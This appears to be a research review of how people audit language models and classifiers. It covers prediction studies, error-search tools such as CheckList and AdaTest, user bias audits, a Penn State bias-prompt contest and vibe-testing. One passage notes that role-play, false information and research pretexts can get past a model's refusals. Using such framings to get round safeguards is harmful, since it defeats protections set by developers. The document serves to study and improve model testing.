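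For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A version of BERT trained on the survey learned to predict when they would. Given one pair in which people had changed their estimate and one in which they had not, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their view more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

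One respondent explained their reasoning by writing, "This question is just math, it should know". This inference is reasonable for a person but can fail for a language model. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved an economics problem and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

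In a smaller test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues asked people to make the same inferences about other people. The more confident respondents were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did, but the relationship was less clear for language models. People may be applying expectations that work well for humans to language models.

Mistaken inferences of this kind can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who tests both might give the first only arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among the subjects, the second model will get a third of its questions wrong, while the first will get none wrong.

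Vafa and colleagues report some evidence that this happens with real models. They scored eight models on how well the models' performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst for users who required 99% confidence. The second finding is weak because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from the trained version of BERT, not directly from people.

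The respondents did not choose the first question, and they estimated whether an answer would be correct rather than predicting the answer itself, so the study doesn't measure how well people probe a model. It does suggest that an auditor could easily make the mistake of asking a hard question, getting a good answer and skipping the easy ones.

### Predicting language models since 2025

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people chose their own test inputs for a current language model and then predicted its answers to new ones. The closest study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question prepared by the researchers. They predicted first without seeing GPT-4's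 explanation of its original answer, and then again after seeing it.

The volunteers predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 predictions in 700 that could be due to chance or practice. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

Without explanations, the volunteers' accuracy depended heavily on how the follow-up differed from the original question. It was 82% when only a word such as "some" or "all" changed, but 36%, worse than guessing, when the follow-up reversed an assumption behind the original. Many volunteers expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, which is sensible for nearly identical questions but not when an important condition has changed. An auditor who could submit more questions might have discovered where this rule fails, but the volunteers could not submit any.

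In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), participants wrote the standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and estimated how strongly it would show traits such as empathy or flattery. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits in the analysis. However, the researchers calculated the "true" strength of each trait from the model's internal activity, not from what the chatbot wrote, so some of the mismatch may come from the measure.

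One reason for the lack of human experiments may be that researchers have begun to use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes this trend to the difficulty of running human studies at scale. Hong and Roth's results suggest that the substitution is risky. On the questions given to both, their language-model judge made the same prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time. In the wider tests, explanations raised average accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and about 31 for a weaker one, compared with two points for the volunteers. The figures are not fully comparable, because the judges also worked with explanations from two other models and could decline to guess. Still, a researcher who had tested only the judges would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

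## Experiments in which people search for a model's errors

People who cannot predict a model's ordinary decisions may still be good at finding its mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment, a list of 40 cue words helped people reverse BERT's decisions but did not help them predict those decisions. Researchers who study how people search for errors usually compare the number of errors found with different testing methods. Most of the models in these experiments were text classifiers from 2022 or earlier, so the error counts are weak evidence about current language models, but the findings about search methods may stay relevant for longer.

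### Paying people for a classifier's most confident mistakes

A firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech needs to know which of these pages its classifier misses. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) show why random sampling is a slow way to find them. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. A person checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. About 1,000 of the pages they read would be harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

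Testers often save effort by checking the web pages that the classifier labels with the least confidence. This finds many errors, but it makes testers less likely to check pages that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call these errors "unknown unknowns". To find them, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit the addresses of pages that the classifier would mislabel.

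The researchers needed several attempts to find a pay scheme that worked. At first, workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that trusted human judges said the classifier got wrong. The judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's output immediately. After that, most of the pages workers submitted were harmless ones that the classifier flagged, because these were easier to find, and some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the job in two, one for offensive pages that the classifier missed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and less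 confident errors earned proportionally less.

The researchers tested this scheme on two classifiers and compared the results with a random sample.

| Classifier | Errors in the random sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

The random sample contained equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. This made it a more demanding comparison than a plain random sample, because it included more pages about which the classifier was unsure. Most of the errors in the sample were cases the classifier almost got right. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence. If that share held for the hate-speech classifier, about 7 in every 100 submissions exposed an error of this kind.

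However, the table's percentage for random sampling counts every page sampled, while the percentage for workers counts only the pages they submitted. Workers saw the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop pages it classified correctly. The share of errors among all the pages they tried must have been lower than 27%, by an amount that depends on how many they dropped. For an auditor who pays for each query, the advantage over random sampling could be much smaller than threefold.

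The number of errors is also a poor measure of the number of distinct problems. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the errors that workers had found to see whether they had anything in common. They concluded that the errors came from whole areas that the original model had missed, not from isolated odd pages. So 27 errors could have only a few causes, and a developer may be able to fix many of them at once.

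### Contradicting rules extracted from the model

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gave workers a clue about where a classifier might fail. A program first extracted short rules that approximated the classifier's confident decisions. For example, a rule might say that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". Each worker then received a real review that fitted the rule and that the classifier confidently called positive. If the review was actually negative, the worker had found an error. If it was positive, the worker had to edit it until it was negative but still fitted the rule, perhaps by writing that even the best scene was dull.

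The edited review is a positive test of the extracted rule, because the rule predicts that the classifier will call the review positive. The worker knows the review is negative, so the test exposes an error if the rule describes the classifier correctly. If the classifier labels the review negative, the rule was wrong.

Vandenhof and Law tried this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, using a simple classifier that gave a weight to each word. They awarded a point for each confident error and subtracted a penalty for each action a worker took. Their method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher, respectively, than an algorithm that picked suspicious texts from an existing collection. Seeing the rules helped workers a great deal with the food reviews and text messages, but not with the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly. Another algorithm selected which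 rule to show next, favouring the most promising, but choosing at random worked about as well.

The percentages depend on the costs that the researchers assigned to workers' actions, so they do not measure how many more errors people found. The researchers also created blind spots on purpose by removing a group of similar texts from each classifier's training data. A model without such a gap might have had fewer errors for the workers to find.

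This kind of search is harder with images. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, argue that asking workers to make new images that fool a model is unrealistic, and that finding suitable ones on the web is also difficult. In their method, people describe existing images in words. The method flags an image as a possible error if the images that people describe similarly to it differ from those that the model treats as similar to it. This could reveal that a model trained without images of aeroplanes labels one a bird with high confidence, but people don't choose the test images. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, 2023), testers have some choice, and begin by describing a group of images to test, such as stop signs.

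### Writing tests from a checklist

Testers working without a guide may never think to test negation, or whether a model treats different names alike. CheckList, a method from 2020, gives testers of language models a grid to fill in. One side lists abilities the model should have, such as understanding vocabulary, recognising names and handling negation. The other lists three types of test: minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation (Alshahrani, 2022, in a write-up of *Beyond Accuracy*). The table gives invented examples for a model that decides whether a restaurant review is positive.

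| Type of test | What the tester specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right answer to a simple input | "The soup was not good" is negative |
| Invariance | A change that should make no difference | Replacing the waiter's name leaves the verdict the same |
| Directional expectation | A change that should push the answer one way | Adding "The staff were rude" does not make the verdict more positive |

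The last two types are useful when nobody is sure of the right answer. A tester may not know whether a lukewarm review should count as positive, but can still check that changing the waiter's name doesn't change the model's answer. CheckList also includes software that produces many inputs from one sentence by filling in blanks the tester leaves, such as for the dish and the adjective.

In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as practitioners without it. They therefore found almost 50% more bugs per test, so writing more tests doesn't fully explain the gain. In a separate trial, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, used CheckList and found new bugs even though the model had already been tested extensively. The trial had no comparison group, so the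 team might have found some of the same bugs by spending the time on its usual methods.

People choose the tests while they fill in the grid, but they end up with a fixed test set that they can run on any number of models. Later testing of one of the same models showed that such a set can miss a lot.

### A language model proposes tests and a person selects them

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe AdaTest, a tool that uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write most of the tests. The tester begins with a few tests on one topic, all of which the target model may pass. AdaTest shows GPT-3 about seven of them and asks for more like them. It tends to put the tests that came closest to exposing a failure at the end of the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most. GPT-3 typically writes 25 to 150 new tests, and AdaTest runs them all through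 the target model and sorts them by how badly it does. The tester looks at the top few, keeps those that are valid and on topic, and starts another round.

Repeating this moves the tests step by step towards a failure. One tester studying negation in a sentiment model accepted four suggestions in turn. The first was "This is not good", which the model gave no chance of being positive. In the other three, the writer had not thought much of a dish. The model's confidence that these were positive rose from 0.28 for a pizza to 0.60 for Thai escargot and 0.94 for eggs.

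The first sentence showed no sign of a problem. The model still answered the second correctly, but its confidence had started to rise, and the program used that rise to decide where to look next. An auditor who sees only a yes-or-no verdict would not get this signal. The tester's judgement also matters, because some suggestions are wrong. For example, GPT-3 suggested that the model should not call "I am tired of being silenced" negative, and the tester had to reject this.

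Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with experience in machine learning and language processing. The participants tested Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that suggested the next words of a sentence. Each participant did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with each tool, and started each task from four tests that the model passed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers built a web interface for CheckList that also showed the model's output in real time. They did not count invalid tests or near-duplicates.

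Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The advantage held for both models and every topic. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was one test.

An earlier CheckList test set had tested Microsoft's classifier on the same topics. The classifier got only 4% wrong on one test that included clearly positive sentences, and none wrong on a test of negated positive sentences. The participants still found many failures on both kinds of sentence within minutes. For example, the classifier labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. Microsoft may have changed the service between the two studies, but more likely the earlier tests varied too little to reveal these failures.

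The reported gain was larger for people without technical training. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 Americans, half of them progressive and half conservative, to test Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. The participants looked for political statements that they would consider appropriate to post but that Perspective scored as toxic. For each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes writing their own statements, with the score updating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

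Participants in this study always used AdaTest second, so they had already practiced on the topic and may have reused ideas from the first five minutes. This could explain part of the tenfold gain, though probably not most of it. The comparison with experts did not have this problem, because the order of the tools was random.

The participants' political views affected the quality of their tests. When they wrote on behalf of the opposite side, people from that side were half as likely to agree that the statements were appropriate to post. An auditor may therefore need to know a community well to judge whether the model has made a mistake about it, even when a program writes the tests.

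Both studies measure failures found per minute of a person's time. AdaTest sends every proposal to the target model, so a round of 100 proposals that finds three new failures has a yield of 3% per query. A person typing carefully chosen sentences might find more failures per query. AdaTest suits an auditor who has little time but can run many queries, and it might be a poor choice for one limited to 50 queries.

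People also do less of the work than in self-directed probing. Ribeiro and Lundberg think most of the gain among non-experts came from the language model's automatic search, combined with gradual progress towards inputs that make the tested model fail. The experiments therefore support giving testers a program that writes probes, but do not show that people are good at choosing probes themselves.

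### Six auditors and their hypotheses

Testers using AdaTest could steer GPT-3 only by giving it examples. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, a new version that let testers ask for tests in plain words, such as sentences about friendship. It also added templates based on how six researchers of algorithmic harm approached testing, a tree showing the topics covered so far, and a "not sure" option for answers that are hard to judge.

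Rastogi and colleagues had six employees of a large technology company try their modified version of AdaTest for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures per minute on average. Rastogi and colleagues compared this with earlier studies, in which participants found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest. Participants in those studies had easier tasks, with an assigned topic and some starting tests.

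With six people, two tasks and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether the changes to AdaTest made testers faster. The new rate is within the range for the old tool, and the harder tasks may or may not explain why it is not higher. The study can still describe how people work, because the participants thought aloud while the researchers watched.

Participants wrote only about 20% of the tests that the sentiment classifier failed and 37% of those that the bot failed. GPT-3 wrote the rest, often after a participant requested tests based on their own idea. One participant noticed that the sentiment classifier treated explanations of socially stigmatised situations as negative. They asked GPT-3 for sentences that explained a situation and mentioned somebody's criminal record, and eight of the resulting tests failed. They then applied the same idea to religion. AdaTest's search for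 similar sentences would be unlikely to produce this kind of generalisation.

Some participants looked mainly for evidence that supported their hypotheses. One who suspected bias against Mormons asked the program for sentences showing such bias but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, and so could not tell whether the classifier was reacting to the mention of Mormons or to the hostile wording. Two others thought that the bot was bad at simple arithmetic and did not save the questions it answered correctly, which counted against their hypothesis. All three participants used positive tests, the kind Wason's students preferred.

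The count of failures also depended on what the participants considered wrong. The bot named Radiohead as probably the best band, and the participants recorded such answers as failures because the bot presented one opinion, often a Western one, as settled. Another tester might have accepted them. The three people testing the bot each marked an average of six answers as "not sure" and about 20 as failures, so counting the doubtful answers as failures could have raised the total by nearly a third.

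### What the interface brings to light

Tools can influence both how many problems people find and what kind. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 non-experts to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person used one of three interfaces. The basic one helped people interpret captions, group them and collect evidence for their hypotheses. The second added a tool for masking part of an image, and the third added one for filtering captions by the words in them.

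People with the masking tool could test which details of an image affected its caption. If the model called a cook a woman, for instance, they could cover the kitchen and see whether the caption changed. The filtering tool revealed broader differences in the language the model used for men and women. Such differences rarely show in a single caption, but they may stand out when a person reads all the captions containing a particular word. Mohammadzadeh adds in *Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning* that the interface influenced how people formed hypotheses and how they became confident in them.

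Everyone worked from the same 80 images, which the researchers had chosen in advance to bring out gender bias in occupations, according to CHI 2026 map's review of *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2026), which quotes the paper. Only the masking tool let people create new inputs, so the people with the filtering tool drew different conclusions because they could arrange the same images differently. An auditor who has used up their queries might still learn something new by sorting the outputs in another way.

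The researchers had no complete list of the model's biases, so they could not determine which interface exposed more of them. The choice of images also made some findings much more likely than others. People who look for gender bias in pictures of workers will probably find occupational stereotypes, but are unlikely to find that the model describes older people badly.

### Exploratory and scripted testing of ordinary software

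Software engineers have more directly compared choosing tests along the way with following a plan. In exploratory testing, the tester chooses each test based on what the program has just done, much as in self-directed probing. In scripted testing, the tester works through a fixed set of test cases from a document.

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007), in *Defect Detection Efficiency*, had 79 advanced software engineering students test an open-source program by hand. The program contained both real defects and defects the researchers had added. Each student did one 90-minute session of scripted testing, for which they prepared test cases beforehand, and one of exploratory testing. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many defects the students found, or in how serious or hard to detect these were, but scripted testing led to more false reports. In *Are test cases needed?*,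 Itkonen and Mäntylä (2014) repeated the comparison with 51 students and again found no difference in the number of defects. Exploratory testing again took less preparation and led to fewer false reports.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. In four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students, the exploratory testers found significantly more defects in 90 minutes than the scripted testers, and the number of false reports did not differ significantly. The result probably differed because the scripted testers had to write their test cases during the 90 minutes, which left them less time to run them.

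The results are consistent if the main benefit of exploratory testing is that it saves preparation. When somebody else has already done the preparation, choosing tests along the way seems to find about as many defects as following a script. The saving favours exploratory testing for a single audit. A company that tests every new version of a model can reuse the same script, so the effort of writing it matters less.

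These experiments used ordinary programs, whose menus and documented functions suggest what to test and what should happen. A chatbot offers less guidance on both, which makes it harder to write a good test script and also harder to know what to explore, so the results may not carry over to AI models.

### How common the errors are and how many remain

How many failures people find depends partly on their tools, so a high number does not necessarily mean the model is bad. In the study of ten experts, people found about five times as many failures per minute in the same sentiment classifier with one tool as with another. People also usually cannot calculate an error rate from hand-picked inputs, as the loan example showed.

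A count of failures also ignores how often each failure occurs in use. Restaurant customers probably write "I really like this place" every day and seldom review Thai escargot, but a failure on either kind of sentence adds one to the count in an AdaTest session.

The yield also does not show how many kinds of failure the testers missed. The six people who used AdaTest++ created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. This may partly reflect their different tasks and their freedom to pick any subject. But if each tester explores different topics, a seventh would probably have found something the six missed.

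Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area, and an auditor could adapt it. Suppose two people search a model separately and each find ten errors. If five errors appear on both lists, a simple estimate of the total number of errors is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If only one appears on both, the estimate is 100. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. People with similar habits find the same obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low. An exception that neither person would think to test, such as the loan model's excluded postal district, does not affect the estimate.

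### Test sets written against one model

Developers may want to keep the failures that people find and test other models on them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for collecting such failures. People write inputs that a current model gets wrong but that another person would get right. The aim is a harder benchmark, because models had begun to score very highly on the older ones.

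A test set made of questions that one model got wrong is biased against that model. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly and their mistakes are unrelated. If testers collect 100 questions that the first model gets wrong, it scores zero on them and the second scores about 90%, although users would find the two models equally reliable. If the models share some weaknesses, the gap is smaller but does not disappear.

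*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the problem mostly with existing test sets that a program had made harder by removing the questions that were easy for a chosen model. The resulting rankings were unstable and depended heavily on which of 18 models had been used for the filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose right answer human annotators disagreed about, so a model could lose points for an answer that some annotators considered right. Smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a model gave similar results, and the model they had tried to fool was disadvantaged the most.

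AdaTest's tests show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests they had developed on Microsoft's sentiment classifier and ran them on Google's. Most topics exposed failures immediately, but the tests about immigration exposed none. After one more round of suggestions, they found that Google's classifier labeled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. The enlarged set exposed no failures in Amazon's classifier, but another round of suggestions did. Without the extra rounds, both classifiers would have appeared to have no failures on the topic.

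A test set also loses much of its value once developers have trained a model on it. Ribeiro and Lundberg corrected a model that labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative, but it then began to label strongly worded ones as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The corrected model would have passed the original tests, so finding the new errors required another search.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied how well adversarial questions, which are written to fool a model, work as training data. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources. This is indirect evidence about testing,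 but it suggests that questions written to fool a model differ from ordinary ones in more than difficulty.

A fairer way to compare two models is to have testers of similar skill search each one from scratch for the same length of time, with the order of the models varied from tester to tester. A buyer would then learn which model's errors are easier for a determined person to find. That matters if people will try to break the model. A buyer who cares about ordinary use also needs each model's error rate on a random sample of real inputs.

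## What auditors do in practice: observed audits by users and testers

In the experiments with CheckList and AdaTest, researchers gave people a tool and often a topic. People who audit a system unaided have to decide what to look for as well as how to test it. They usually start from something they have experienced or heard about, then change one detail of the input, reword it, or follow up on a surprising answer. Most studies of this kind of testing are about people looking for social bias. The researchers recorded what people tried and what they thought they had found, but rarely how many queries they used, so nobody can calculate findings per query from these studies.

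### Where the ideas for searches come from

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people look for harmful behaviour in Google Images. Each participant spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud. They began with five searches that the researchers expected to return biased results. Searching for a librarian, for example, brought up mostly white women, and searching for a thug brought up mostly Black men. The participants then invented their own searches. For the next 14 days, 22 of them kept a diary of potentially harmful behaviour on any online system.

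Participants drew their ideas largely from their own lives. Seventeen of the 23 mentioned their own background, people they knew or things they had seen in the media. One searched for "gamer" because she and her partner had talked about how few women play video games. Another tried "image of a maid" after remembering the Black maids in the film *The Help*. Participants also got ideas from the software, as when one typed "nagging" and noticed that Google kept suggesting "wife". Others built on the researchers' examples, trying "criminal" and "police" after looking for a thug.

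Of the 160 reports in the diaries, 86 resulted from deliberate searching. The other 74, nearly half, came from ordinary use, when people came across something they were not looking for.

An auditor's experience can make one suspicion much more likely than the thousands of others, as the tip about the postal district did in the loan example. It helps less with problems that nobody in the group has met. DeVos and colleagues recruited people from marginalised groups first for this reason, but nobody who volunteered described themselves as very conservative, so the group may have been less likely to notice some political biases.

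Users can cover a wider range of inputs by pooling their results. When Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, they tested it on different photographs and posted evidence for and against one another's theories.

### Following up a search result

Fourteen participants compared results to make sense of them. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then for "bad neighborhood". Others, who had seen mostly women nagging men, tried "men nagging other men", "nagging man" and "man nagging", and still could not get pictures of men nagging. Together, these searches are better evidence than the original one, because a quirk of one phrase is unlikely to affect the others in the same way.

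Google Images suits this method because each search returns a grid of pictures. One participant spotted a wedding picture that was not Western, and only then remarked that the others all were. A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so a person has to ask the same question repeatedly to see a similar pattern.

The participants often disagreed about what a grid showed. Some took one or two pictures of a group as a sign that it was under-represented, while others took them as proof that it was represented. They also had different standards for what the results should look like. One thought that a search for professors could fairly show mostly white men if most professors are white men. Seven assumed that the results were probably accurate and drew conclusions about the world from them. One of these seven saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that women must dominate the field. Someone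 who reasons this way can't identify errors in the results, because they have no independent standard to compare them with.

DeVos and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a biased result, then decided they had found one on little or no evidence. But these searches were positive tests, which can still fail to produce the expected result. One participant expected "cooking" to show mainly women at home, saw that it did not, and dropped the idea.

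In later workshops, small groups discussed selected diary reports and had trouble identifying what had caused the behaviour. One group wondered whether some pictures of earrings had come from a search or an advertisement. Another could not judge a complaint about YouTube's recommendations without knowing the person's age, gender and search history. If a system adapts to each user, an auditor needs to log the account and its settings as well as the inputs so that other people can interpret the outputs.

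### A competition to elicit biased answers

In autumn 2023, Penn State University held a three-week contest for prompts that make AI tools give biased answers, with prizes of $250 to $1,000. Guo, Venkit and colleagues analysed the results in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (2025). Fifty-two students and staff submitted 75 valid prompts, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. About three-quarters of the entries used ChatGPT.

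The researchers excluded nine prompts for low quality or other reasons and tested the other 66 on nine language models. They counted 53 as reproducible and sorted these into eight kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Gender | Assuming that an engineer is a man |
| Race, ethnicity or religion | Assuming that a criminal is Black or Muslim |
| Age | Preferring a younger person for a job |
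| Disability | Not imagining a disabled person as a chief executive |
| Language | Giving speakers of a dialect smaller homes |
| History | Justifying wars that Western countries started |
| Culture | Describing Western countries as safer than others |
| Politics | Favouring a Democratic candidate over a Republican |

The reproducibility test was lenient. The researchers rewrote 35 of the prompts as choices between two options and ran each one 20 times on every model. A prompt passed if any of the nine models chose the same option in more than 70% of its runs. If all the models had chosen at random, about 32% of these prompts would have passed.

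The direction of the preference did not matter in the retest either. One entrant had submitted the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse, because he was late" and asked who was late. The model answered that the doctor was late, which the entrant took as an assumption that doctors are men. A model that always answered "the nurse" in the retest would also have counted as reproducing this bias.

The other 31 prompts asked for a story or other free text, and passed if any model gave one biased answer. One of them asked for a scenario about an engineer harassed at work, and the retest checked whether the story assumed that the engineer was male. A model that made half of its engineers men would almost certainly have been counted as biased. Many of the 53 prompts may well reveal real biases, but the number is weak evidence of this. It also isn't a success rate for probing, because nobody recorded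 how many prompts the entrants tried before choosing which to submit.

### How the entrants found their prompts

About six months after the contest, Guo and colleagues interviewed nine of the entrants and identified seven strategies. Several of these came from only one person, so the list shows the range of methods but not how common each one is.

Some of the strategies help a person decide what to ask about:

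- **Using one's own knowledge.** An entrant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about subjects they knew well enough to recognise a one-sided answer.
- **Asking leading questions on controversial topics.** Entrants asked about the false statements of different politicians, for example, to see whether the model treated the parties alike.
- **Probing for under-represented groups.** One entrant requested ten love stories and found no gay couples in any of them.

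A fourth strategy is to pose a hypothetical scenario, which makes it harder for the model to avoid answering. One entrant asked the model to choose between a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old for a data-analysis task and to reply only with its choice. Restricting the reply this way makes answers easy to compare, but it may also produce a preference that would not appear if the model could answer that age was irrelevant.

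The other strategies were giving the model a role to play, feeding it false information and claiming that the request was for research. These can get past a model's refusals, but they also change what the auditor is testing. If an auditor tells a chatbot to play a bigot and it makes a bigoted remark, the auditor learns that it follows the instruction, but not how it treats an ordinary user.

Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* presents contest entrants' intuitive prompts as a match for experts' technical ones. But no group of experts competed, and the researchers compared only the kinds of strategy each group uses, not how well they work. Several of the nine interviewees also studied or worked in computing. The better argument for such contests is that people think of things that are not on a specialist's list. The winning entry, for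 example, showed that models judged a person with clear skin more trustworthy than one with acne.

### One entrant's sequence of prompts

One of the interviewees, who worked in informatics, asked an AI tool for a series of pictures:

| Request | People in the picture |
|---|---|
| Academics at a conference | Men and women |
| Academics at a computer science conference | Men and women, but more men |
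| Academics winning awards at a computer science conference | Only men |

Each request adds one detail to the previous one, but chance could also explain the differences between the pictures if the entrant saw only one for each request. If each of five people in a picture has a 70% chance of being a man, about one picture in six will show only men, whether or not anyone is winning an award.

An auditor who wanted to know the model's rule would next repeat each request, perhaps ten times, and count the women. If the difference persisted, the auditor could ask for academics winning awards at a literature conference. If the women disappeared from those pictures too, awards alone would be enough to exclude them. If women still appeared, the effect would depend on the combination of awards and computer science. Replacing "winning awards" with "receiving a prize" would show whether the result depended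 on the exact wording.

The entrant had no need to do any of this, because the contest required only a screenshot of a biased output and an explanation.

### What 254 people concluded about a chatbot

People who find nothing wrong also draw conclusions. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The participants had 551 conversations, about two each, and could flag anything that concerned them. They mostly tested topics related to their everyday use of chatbots and often did not find the problems they expected.

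Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

Some increase in trust is reasonable after a search that finds nothing. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a fault that would show in one relevant answer out of ten. After five good answers, that chance should fall to 37%. Even someone who finds a problem may reasonably trust the chatbot more if they had expected it to do much worse. The increase is a change between ratings made before and after the session, so it may also have come from using a helpful chatbot for a while.

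*Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, from the University of Maryland, reports that many participants treated a session of trick questions as a personal audit. They often looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. It would be a mistake to extend the trust gained this way to faults that the questions could not have revealed. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might still write warmer job references for men than for women. No single reference would reveal this, so a person would have to request references for a man and a woman with the same record and compare them, preferably several times.

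Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may have the right instincts about what could be wrong with a chatbot but are not well equipped to find it. This is plausible, but a participant who looked for political bias and found none may have asked poor questions, or the chatbot may not have been biased. Only someone who knew the chatbot's faults could tell which.

The other observations of auditors at work have the same gap. The diary study produced 160 reports and the contest 53 reproducible prompts, but nobody knows how many harmful behaviours the participants missed, or whether those were worse. A partial check is to compare users' findings with problems that specialists have found. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that laypeople using the audit tool IndieLabel found the known problems with the toxicity scorer Perspective, as well as some new ones. The specialists'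 list was therefore incomplete, and the combined list may be too.

### Judging a model from a few prompts

Many people test a model to help them write instructions for it or decide whether to use it, without thinking of this as an audit. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people who were not AI experts a prototype tool for designing a chatbot. The tool let participants evaluate prompts systematically, but they tried prompts opportunistically and generalised from single outputs.

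This can easily lead people to think a change helped when it did nothing. Suppose a chatbot follows an instruction 70% of the time, however the instruction is worded. If a person tries one wording and then another, there is a 21% chance that the first will fail and the second will work (0.3 × 0.7). In that case, the person will probably conclude that the new wording solved the problem.

People with technical experience often test informally too. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or judging a model by trying it on one's own prompts or tasks. Nearly half were AI experts, and nearly all the rest were other technical practitioners. Eighty-two per cent had vibe-tested a model, though people who volunteer for such a survey on social media are probably keener on testing than most. Respondents most often tried tasks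 from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. Some repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed, and some reused favourite prompts on every new model, which amounts to a small fixed test set.

Eighty-six per cent said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Some of these impressions may be due to small samples. If one model succeeds on 80% of a person's tasks and another on 85%, and the person tries ten tasks on each, the weaker model will succeed on more tasks about 27% of the time.

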